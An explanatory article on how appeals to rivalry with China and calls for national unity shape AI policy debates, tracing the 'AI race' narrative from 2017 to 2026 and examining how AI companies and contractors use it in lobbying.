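# Appeals to national unity and rivalry in debates about AI development, and their effects on safety

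## What are appeals to unity and rivalry in debates about AI?

Appeals to unity and rivalry are arguments that a country, an alliance or a company should unite to develop advanced artificial intelligence quickly, because a dangerous competitor will otherwise develop it first. Politicians, company executives and campaigners all make them. In the United States, the competitor is nearly always China. These appeals matter for AI safety because most safety measures, such as months of testing before a release or a pause in training, slow a developer down, and appeals to rivalry present delay as helping the competitor.

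A mention of a competitor can be an appeal to rivalry or part of a factual question about what the competitor can and wants to do. Kelly and Feng (2026) separate the two in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, a conversation on the American radio network NPR. Emily Feng, the network's White House correspondent, first gives President Donald Trump's reason for backing rapid development, which is that if America does not build this technology first, however dangerous it may be, China will. She then asks whether China can build the most capable models faster than the United States, which she says still has a substantial lead in hardware and software, and whether China even wants to. Chinese planning documents show a wish to develop AI and apply it fast, but a model that could destroy humanity is arguably not in China's interest either.

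Answers to Feng's questions are factual claims about competition, and they don't determine how a government should handle testing or licensing. A speaker makes an appeal when they treat the competition as enough to decide what the government should do. The appeal may still be a good argument, since if a rival would misuse a technology, that is a reason to want to be ahead of them. But the argument needs premises beyond the fact of competition, and speakers often leave some of them out.

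### The vocabulary

*Rivalry framing* means presenting AI development mainly as a contest against a named opponent, so that people judge choices by who gets ahead. For example, Bolt (2026) quoted Trump's line "Whoever Wins AI, Wins" in the headline of *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, an article for the conservative site Townhall.

A *unity appeal* is a call for a group to act as one, often by setting disagreement aside. One way to make it is to tell dissenters whom they are helping. Speaking by phone to a technology conference in September 2026, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and said that the critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to happen, a group that "could also be China", as Financial Express reported. In October, according to SMARTmania's *Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*, he called anyone who says "artificial" instead of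 "super" intelligence an enemy. (His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. He has gone on saying "AI" himself.)

*Demonisation* goes further than rivalry framing by describing a rival as so malign or reckless that its success would be intolerable. An example would be the argument that Beijing would use superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, to enslave the world, and that no risk taken at home could be worse. Rivalry framing does not require demonisation. According to Enikos' *Τραμπ*, Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026, just after returning from a summit in China, that he got along well with China, and he called people who object to this stupid.

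A *race* is a contest whose contestants think that being first matters. An *arms race* is a race in weapons, where each side builds because the other does, as Britain and its European competitors built warships in the late nineteenth century. Being first in AI would matter enormously if it gave a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in 2014. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, described to Lawfare an earlier proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" that would widen the country's lead and then build superintelligence. Such a plan makes most sense if the lead could be decisive, but it might not be. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, has set out eight scenarios for AI. In one, as his PBS interviewer put it, a country that fell behind could catch up without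 much trouble.

*Securitisation* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures outside normal politics. The Copenhagen School, the scholars who developed the idea in the 1990s, held that this succeeds only when an audience accepts it. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the Trump administration, describes how officials who treat American technological primacy as a national-security imperative can oppose any slowing of AI development as strategically dangerous. Proposals to slow down are then treated as threats rather than as ordinary policy options.

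### One interview taken apart

Trump gave a brief example of the whole appeal in November 2026, three days after his party lost both houses of Congress. Ross Douthat interviewed him at the White House for *60 Minutes*, and CBS broadcast the interview on 8 November (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). When they discussed whether the United States should slow down on AI, Douthat reminded him that industry leaders themselves speak of a 10% chance that the technology destroys humanity (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). Trump answered that the risk "is not nearly as real as they talk" and could be managed. He also gave a reason for carrying on: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

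The appeal needs a single rival, and Trump named China. "It's all between us and China. There's nobody else," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns*. With only two contestants, whatever one gives up the other seems to gain, so restraint seems to help the rival. CNAS (2018), a Washington defence think tank, had named Canada, France and Singapore among the countries that could make great strides in AI. But the description of *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of the podcast Interesting Times with Ross Douthat, also calls the US and China the only countries that matter right now.

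Appeals to rivalry also make claims about what the winner gains. Trump said he had told the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that whoever wins the AI race wins in general, according to Correio Braziliense's *Com derrota no Congresso, Trump aposta em diplomacia e exalta diálogo* (2026). This is close to a claim of decisive strategic advantage, but it includes no explanation of how a better model would give one country power over another. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that discussions of AI often make this leap, going straight from the technology to increased power and skipping the many difficulties of turning software into outcomes.

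*ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (Arab 48, 2026) reports that Trump put China about a year behind the United States and warned that losing the lead would leave America in a very weak position. He treated the narrow lead as a reason to hurry, but it could equally justify using part of that year for testing, and he gave no reason against doing so.

The moral contrast was that "China has no guardrails, by the way." Douthat objected that China has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump half agreed: there, "whatever President Xi says goes", whereas his own power was "pretty strong, but it's not quite that strong". As moral contrasts go this is a mild one, and it sounds nearly as much like envy as like reproach. It does its job all the same. If the rival accepts no limits, then an American rule binds only Americans. (Whether China really lacks rules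 for AI is a question of fact, and a disputable one.)

Finally, these appeals treat caution as a loss. Trump said that he did not "mind guardrails" and would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety legislation, but that he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position". By that test, a rule is acceptable if it does not cost the United States its lead, regardless of how much harm the rule would prevent. Trump did not say outright that winning is worth a catastrophe. When Douthat asked whether America should accept the risks in order to stay ahead, Trump replied, according to The Indian Express, that the dangers were manageable. He illustrated this with a story about officials who told an executive at a large AI company to get ready for jail, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* points out that he offered no name, specific allegation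 or evidence.

Put as an argument, the passage runs roughly as follows:

1. If the United States does not have advanced AI, China will.
2. Whoever wins the race gains great power over the loser.
3. Safety rules slow the United States and do not slow China.
4. Therefore the United States should accept only rules that do not cost it the lead.

This argument has two gaps. Douthat was discussing slowing down, but the first premise is about going without. A country that develops something more slowly can still have it, and may even have it first. The second, larger gap is that the conclusion follows only if the danger of losing the lead outweighs the danger that the rules would remove, and none of the three premises establishes this. The argument relies instead on the remark that the risk from AI is small and manageable. Much of the appeal therefore depends on a technical claim about AI systems,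 which no fact about China can prove.

The administration also may not be acting on its own second premise. Feng noted in September that it had approved sales to China of advanced chips, hardware that would help China win, and she called this a big tension in the policy.

### Who "we" are

In Trump's sentence, "we" means the nation, as it does on his government's website. A menu on the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a November press release, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the top priorities. A leader who speaks for a national "we" can make demands on its members as well as its rivals. At his 20 November press conference, Trump warned American companies of heavy economic penalties if they built data centres abroad.

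Other speakers appeal to an alliance of countries or to a company's staff. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI and limit its adversaries' access to chips. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, wrote to employees in February 2025 that if they greatly increased their efforts, they could win the final race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive work as well as capable humans. Their rivals included other American companies.

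The broadest appeals to unity address all of humanity. In 2023, researchers and the heads of several competing AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement presents the technology as the danger and mentions no human rival.

It helps to check which group a speaker means by "we," because the downside of caution differs between groups. If a rule slows one American company and another American company passes it, the first company loses its place but the country loses nothing. An executive who opposes that rule in the name of the nation is treating the company's loss as the country's.

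### Rhetoric, race and victory

An appeal can have real effects, including bad ones, whether or not it is accurate. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of running one, and of somebody winning it, which helps to separate an appeal's effects from its accuracy.

Talk of an AI race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it makes patient deliberation look like delay and gives people in other countries reason to think a race is on. In an actual race, competitors also have an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict between them grows, whether or not anyone wins. If the technology really does confer great power, a win would be dangerous in itself because it would concentrate that power in one group.

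Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh apply this last point to any winner, including one's own side, whereas in the November interview winning is a danger only if China wins. Each danger also calls for a different remedy. Better information might counter false talk of a race, but it would do nothing about a real one, which needs something like rules that bind all the competitors. Neither remedy would limit what a winner could do afterwards.

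Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, such as companies' competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announced goal of global leadership. They briefly explored framings that might foster collaboration instead. Rhetoric and real competition can also reinforce each other. Paul Scharre, in an article that CNAS (2019) excerpted, argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use and endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

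### Is "arms race" the right name?

Scharre objected that the phrase "AI arms race" draws attention to the wrong risk. Another objection is that it misdescribes AI, and Lewis, at CEPA, makes this case most bluntly. In an arms race, states stockpile weapons in response to each other, and an observer can tell who is ahead by counting battleships or missiles. Lewis argues that AI is a software tool, not easily made lethal, which dozens of private companies develop for profit. There are so many statistics on national success, he says, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". He adds that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, though the internet changed a great deal. Heather Roff, a scholar of military technology, also rejected the arms-race label for AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019.

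Lewis thinks that declarations of an arms race are usually political tools, used to press for more spending, criticise incumbents, or call for measures against perceived risks. Campaigners who want to stop "the AI arms race" therefore use the same metaphor as officials who want to win it.

Even if Lewis is right about the word, I would say less follows than he suggests if the matter were only one of labels, but the military facts complicate it.

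## How did AI development come to be described as a national race?

The label "arms race" spread despite early objections. *(K)ein „AI Arms Race"* (Diehl and Lambach, 2022), a German essay on how the narrative arose, concluded that there is clearly some kind of competition over AI but that it is not a classical arms race, although the narrative persists. The narrative has no single origin, and in each version someone else started the race. Americans usually date it from a 2017 Chinese plan. The officials who wrote that plan described developed countries as already competing, and European leaders describe a contest in which the United States and China took an early lead.

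### From a Chinese plan to American export controls

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others who think the race story is largely wrong, so its history argues for a position. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Vladimir Putin added to the alarm that September by telling Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

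In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of the site's users. He warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If the law restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules. He was arguing for less government intervention, at least in Facebook's case, whereas others who cited China's progress wanted the American government to do more.

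Later that year Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Its 2021 report gave official backing to the idea of an AI race, stating that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commissioners recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Some of their own companies stood to gain from these measures.

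In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them, and from then on competing with China also meant slowing it down. Some of the officials behind the controls had come from the commission or from a think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### AGI as the finish line

Up to this point, nobody had said very clearly what winning meant. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in Washington over the next two years: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together, these ideas defined winning as reaching AGI first.

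In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". The same year, Amodei proposed his coalition of democracies, and a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. In January 2025, reporters from the news site Axios wrote that "every background conversation we had with President Biden's high command came back to China".

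This version of the race has much higher stakes. If AGI brings lasting dominance, a country that comes second could lose its independence, rather than just market share as in an ordinary industrial competition, so any delay looks reckless. But a system powerful enough to decide the fate of nations would also be the worst one to build carelessly. Biden's administration acted on both concerns to some extent. It restricted chip exports, and in October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

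### 2025: the same rival, a different race

Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models, apparently at a fraction of the cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed Trump was right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

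The order of events does not support Sacks very well. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so R1 became a justification for a decision that Trump's party had already made. Deregulation was also not the only policy that R1 was used to support. Amodei concluded from the same model that the United States needed tighter export controls, which suggests that people treat a rival's unexpected advance as confirmation of what they already wanted.

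The new administration still described a race against China, but changed the goal from reaching AGI first to winning market share. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", meaning the chips, models and software on which other countries build. The two goals imply opposite policies on chip sales. In a race to AGI, every advanced chip sold to China helps the other side. But if the race is for market share, a Chinese company that runs its models on American chips is a customware customer whom China's own chipmakers have lost. On that view, the chip sales that Emily Feng called a big tension in American policy are nearly a measure of success.

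The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025 under the main title "Winning the Race", made the idea of a national AI race official doctrine. In its epigraph, Trump states that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and refers to its rivals as "our global competitors". The plan's first sentence, as quoted by Asia Times, is "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan then argues that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that "the United States and its allies" must win this race just as America won the space race. This wording includes allies, though the plan's official web page opens with "America" alone.

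A race for dominance has no finish line, because a country that wants to remain unchallenged must stay ahead for as long as anyone else can compete. Scott, a former American diplomat, notes in the essay *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race, the plan's main comparison, had milestones everybody could recognise, such as orbit and the Moon landing, whereas AI has none. The same comparison is also used to argue for diplomacy. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, recommends it because the space race led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports her view that this shows diplomacy can turn a high-stakes rivalry into a system of rules.

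The plan's contents are less one-sided than its title. Its more than 90 proposed actions include research into how AI systems work internally and government testing of the most capable models for national-security risks. But people abroad read the first line too, and the White House promoted its message openly. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House press release issued the day after the plan, announced "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". It also made the appeal to unity personal, quoting Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that America's unique advantage was President Trump.

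On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme that combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to build AI tools for research. The order describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison is a stretch, because the wartime project built one weapon in secret, while Genesis is meant to serve many fields of science with the help of private companies.

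The atomic bomb is also an awkward precedent for a lasting lead in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and argues that rival AI teams would likewise stay close behind the leader. Hatz still defends the analogy as a way to show what will not work for AI and to make ambitious proposals respectable, since governments seriously discussed handing atomic technology to an international body after 1945. The Genesis comparison draws on the urgency of nuclear history but omits such proposals for control.

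In 2026 the race was sometimes described as the United States against every other country. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States" set the global standard. Taken literally, this excludes the allies that the Action Plan had counted among the winners. At the time, Bessent was also expected to lead talks with China on AI, and in September Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue.

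The administration's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" also makes it less clear what would count as winning the race, because a country can now claim to lead the world in "super intelligence" before anyone has built a superintelligence.

### China: self-reliance at home, a shared future abroad

The plan that alarmed Washington in 2017 looks different from the Chinese side. Its drafters wrote that AI had "become a new focus of international competition", that "the world's major developed countries" were already treating it as a major strategy, and that China still lagged behind them. China had had a fright of its own. AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called these matches China's Sputnik moment. (Each country, then, has cast the other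 side as the Soviet Union.)

Chinese officials seldom name their competitors. In *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) coded how 15 Chinese policy documents described the world, the other powers and China's own aims. They found virtually no direct reference to the United States or the EU. The documents mostly used the language of economic competition, with confrontational language in discussions of national security. They also contained a good deal about cooperation on standards, research and governance. These results are preliminary, and governments are likely to be polite in published strategy papers.

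The Chinese texts are polite but ambitious. A 2018 white paper on technical standards expressed the hope that China's AI industry would "seize the lead and gain the advantage in global competition". Translation can exaggerate this ambition a little, because the Chinese word often translated as "superpower", as in "manufacturing superpower", literally means "strong country". Even allowing for that, the texts present China as intending to lead.

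In China's domestic political language, "we" means the nation under the Party's direction. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI and use its "new whole-nation system", which means concentrating the efforts of government, companies and universities on a chosen goal. Chinese speakers use the older form, without "new", for the programmes that produced the country's atomic bomb and first satellite, and later its Olympic medals. The phrase is the closest Chinese equivalent to the Manhattan Project comparison, though it refers to a standing method of government rather than a single wartime effort. In this language, the danger is more that foreigners will cut off what China needs than that a rival will build a decisive machine. American export controls have made that fear easy to justify.

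Chinese officials also describe the purpose of AI differently. In an article quoted by Transformer, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the "steam engine, electricity and the internet". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, though the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" towards AGI. This evidence shows that the official account lacks the finish line that Aschenbrenner saw, but it does not establish what Chinese companies and ministries are doing.

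*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that Chinese policy has been consistent since 2017, with its emphasis now widening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy. American policy, by contrast, has changed. According to CERRE, the federal government has moved under the Action Plan to assert influence over the whole AI industry, mainly in the name of beating China, and this brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

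Beijing appeals to foreign audiences in the name of all humanity. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi invokes a "community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase he uses throughout his foreign policy, and says that developing countries in particular should benefit from AI. But in a 2021 paper, the Foreign Ministry also asked countries to "oppose the building of exclusive groups", which was widely understood to mean American-led groups. In practice, Beijing is asking the world to unite against American restrictions.

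In July 2025 China published a global action plan for AI governance, three days after the United States released its own AI plan. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* argues that, despite their different styles, both governments want control, legitimacy and influence. The difference still matters to third countries, which can join an international body more easily than they can support another country's bid for dominance, though inviting them to join can also be a way to compete.

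Chinese state media also publish criticism of the race metaphor itself. Edemilson Paraná (2026) wrote *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* as a guest article for the state-run weekly *Beijing Review*, just after the September summit. He grants that the rivalry is real but argues that the metaphor is self-fulfilling. If each side assumes that any restraint lets the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to both, and American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance then reinforce each other without either government wanting escalation. This is a security dilemma, and the argument is a good one. It is also convenient for China, which is subject to the export controls and would benefit if Washington accepted the argument.

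### Europe: the ally is also the problem

Europe is behind both China and the United States, which is an ally. European leaders mainly talk about *digital sovereignty*, the ability of Europeans to run their digital economy on infrastructure and rules that they control. They are responding more to dependence on foreign technology than to losing a race. American companies supply most of Europe's cloud computing, so politicians who want sovereignty have to worry about the United States as well as China. By "we" they mean the EU and its member states, or sometimes "European values", and they often warn against having to choose between the two countries rather than naming one as the rival.

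The EU long lacked the means to achieve the technological sovereignty it sought. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted a gap between the EU's talk and its achievements, given its limited digital industry and its modest investment compared with that of the United States and China. Europe did lead in rule-making. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, was the first comprehensive law on AI by a major power.

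The Paris AI summit of February 2025 strained that position. Vice President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The German research institute GIGA calls the summit a turning point because it exposed the divide between the EU's human-rights-centred model and the American one. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen denied in her speech that Europe had come too late and said that global leadership was "still up for grabs".

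Two months later the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, with the aim of becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Abiri), a more modest goal than "unquestioned and unchallenged" leadership. The plan includes "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended much the same combination of strict regulation and aggressive industrial policy, while warning that the EU should balance autonomy with democratic oversight to avert an AI arms race. That balance is hard to strike, since arguing that Europe should build data centres because others are building theirs is a race argument, even when it comes from people who oppose a race.

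Some Europeans reject the metaphor as contrary to their countries' interests. The Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces a collection of essays against the metaphor, which Harding's Cambridge project published in June 2026. The economist Diane Coyle argues there that the metaphor harms "middle powers" because it makes a country's interest in AI look like picking a side. Britain and most of the EU are obvious examples of such powers.

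### How common is the frame?

Quotations like these don't show how common it is to describe AI development as a race. For CSET's *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and his colleagues searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters and two American publications, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They counted descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors, and recorded whether the writer was explaining the world, urging a change or criticising the frame.

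The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan that supposedly began the race. The peak may have had little to do with China, because the researchers counted competition between companies as well as between countries, so it is weaker evidence against the usual chronology than it first appears. Most uses of the frame were explanatory. In the United States, the people who most often used it to urge action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department, while those abroad came from the French and Russian governments.

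A year later, a larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and compared four ways of writing about AI.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
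| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but it appeared in only 1.3% of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. More than 95% used none of the frames, and many were plain financial reporting. Over two-fifths of the competition uses came from 2020, when the press was writing much more about AI, but as a share of AI coverage the frame had levelled out after peaking in 2015. Imbrie and colleagues describe general-interest outlets as having "converged" on the frame, which is a strong word given how rarely it appeared.

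The method probably both overcounts and undercounts. It searched for terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "competition" within 20 characters, or three or four words, of a mention of AI. The search would miss a writer who discussed AI in one sentence and the need to beat China in the next, but it might count a company announcing its entry into a competitive AI market. The sources give some reason to worry about overcounting, since three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for about three in ten of the competition uses. Both counts end before ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Action Plan, so they describe the period before the frame became official American policy.

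A frame that is rare in newspapers can still matter if it shapes government strategy. In a 2025 article in the journal *Geopolitics*, Stefka Schmid and three co-authors asked whether AI policy in the United States, China and the EU looked more like an arms race or an innovation race, the ordinary contest to bring out new products. Schmid and Mahlberg, in *AI for border control*, list the comparison's four dimensions: what the contestants stand to gain, who takes part, what motivates them, and what people think the technology is.

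PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a summary by Schmid's research group in Darmstadt, places AI competition somewhere between the two. According to the summary, governments treat innovation as a contribution to national security, mix economic and security aims with a wish for status, and seldom use the opportunities for cooperation that exist. In a German version of the argument, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens"*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose the name "geopolitical innovation race". The term is a classification, not a quantitative finding, but it fits the documents better than "arms race" does. It still includes the word "race", which even critics of the metaphor apparently find hard to avoid.

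The most recent comparison suggests that the rhetoric has hardened. In 2023, Lambach and colleagues had the impression that talk about AI was becoming slightly more down-to-earth, even as relations between Washington and Beijing got worse. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, the same three researchers (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compared government documents from the United States, China and the EU. They report that the results reinforce expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China, with the EU "more as a bystander" that hopes to lead on norms and standards. The earlier paper had results for China only, so the two papers together don't measure a trend.

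Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, looks outside the three powers and describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The researchers had expected rival blocs but found very different organisations arriving at similar priorities, such as holding people accountable for algorithmic decisions, protecting data and preparing workers. These organisations exist to produce agreement, so their documents will tend to contain it, and Turobov's team did not count mentions of a race. But most of the world's governments belong to at least one of these bodies, and for them the American–Chinese contest is only part of AI policy.

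## Who makes these appeals, and what do they gain?

Many of the people who say that America must beat China in AI would profit if the government followed their advice. *When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026), the paper behind Transformer's history of the race story, traces how technology companies have used the contest with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), saying that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

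Case histories can show that someone warned about China while asking for something valuable, but not what that person believed. They also tend to leave out people who gave the same warning and asked for nothing.

### AI companies

OpenAI wrote one of the fullest lists of requests. In March 2025, when the White House's science office was collecting comments for what became the AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page response. The company argues that American AI must prevail over the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and it mentions China in its case for each of its five groups of proposals.

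| What OpenAI asked for | How China came into it |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same works anyway |
| Tax credits, loans, government guarantees and faster permits for data centres and power | Money that America is slow to attract will go to projects the CCP backs |
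| Faster federal purchasing of AI | China has ambitious targets for AI in its own government |
| Strict chip controls on China and wider sales to friendly countries | America must protect its lead and have the world build on its technology |

Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China and says that every proposal invokes it. This is a slight overstatement, since the requests to digitise government archives and to let families spend education savings on AI training, for example, don't mention China. Most of the list would cut OpenAI's costs or bring it customers, and some of it would hamper a competitor. For example, OpenAI suggested that friendly countries might ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. It had described DeepSeek, which gives its models away, in similar terms earlier in the document.

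OpenAI's copyright request shows how heavily these arguments depend on a rival. American law allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission, a doctrine called fair use, and courts were still deciding whether it covers the training of AI models. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use everything and American companies lose fair use. But a company without fair use could still buy licences. That would take money and time, perhaps a great deal of both, but it would not amount to losing the race. OpenAI's better argument is that the restriction would protect authors less than they might hope, because Chinese developers would ignore it. Authors could still collect fees from the American companies, though, and the companies presumably object for that reason.

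The argument about state laws is stronger, because a state can fine a company in San Francisco much more easily than it can stop people from downloading a Chinese model. But this difference supports better enforcement, or one binding federal rule, as much as it supports relief from state laws. OpenAI proposed a federal arrangement that companies could join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis".

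Google asked for similar leeway that month. It said that privacy law as well as copyright could impede access to training data, according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace, according to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

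Companies also pay others to make the case. Meta, which owns Facebook, funds an advocacy group called the American Edge Project. In 2025 the group ran Facebook and television advertisements warning that the United States was in an AI race with China and must protect its "competitive edge". Its chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and give China a chance to get ahead. In 2026 he claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were falling for it. Meta builds data centres and would have to obey the state laws. Viewers who see only the group's name cannot easily tell that Meta funds it.

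These appeals predate today's chatbots. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies and their allies cited the supposed arms race to oppose a federal data-protection law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. It argues that the industry now also wants investment, subsidies and a reputation for being too strategically important to fail.

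### Contractors and investors

Defence contractors can gain sales when the government sees a foreign threat. Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies training data, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. The budget might well have grown without their pressure, since AI improved very quickly in those years.

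Scale also produced the best-known advertisement of this kind. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took a full page of *The Washington Post* to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter from Scale AI with five requests. The first was for the government to divide its AI spending more as leading technology companies do, and then to outspend China. Wang wrote that these companies put about 60% of their investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, whereas the government put roughly 90% into algorithms.

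*Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) explained that Scale had hundreds of thousands of contractors around the world who labelled and generated data for training AI models. A second request, that all federal agencies make their data ready for AI by 2027, would have created more of this work. In April, Wang told a House committee that the country needed a "national AI data reserve", according to The Japan Times. His requests for cheap energy and a review of labour rules were less related to Scale's business. He also asked the government to develop standards for testing advanced models, but he told Albergotti that "safety is not the number one goal" and that "leadership is the number one goal".

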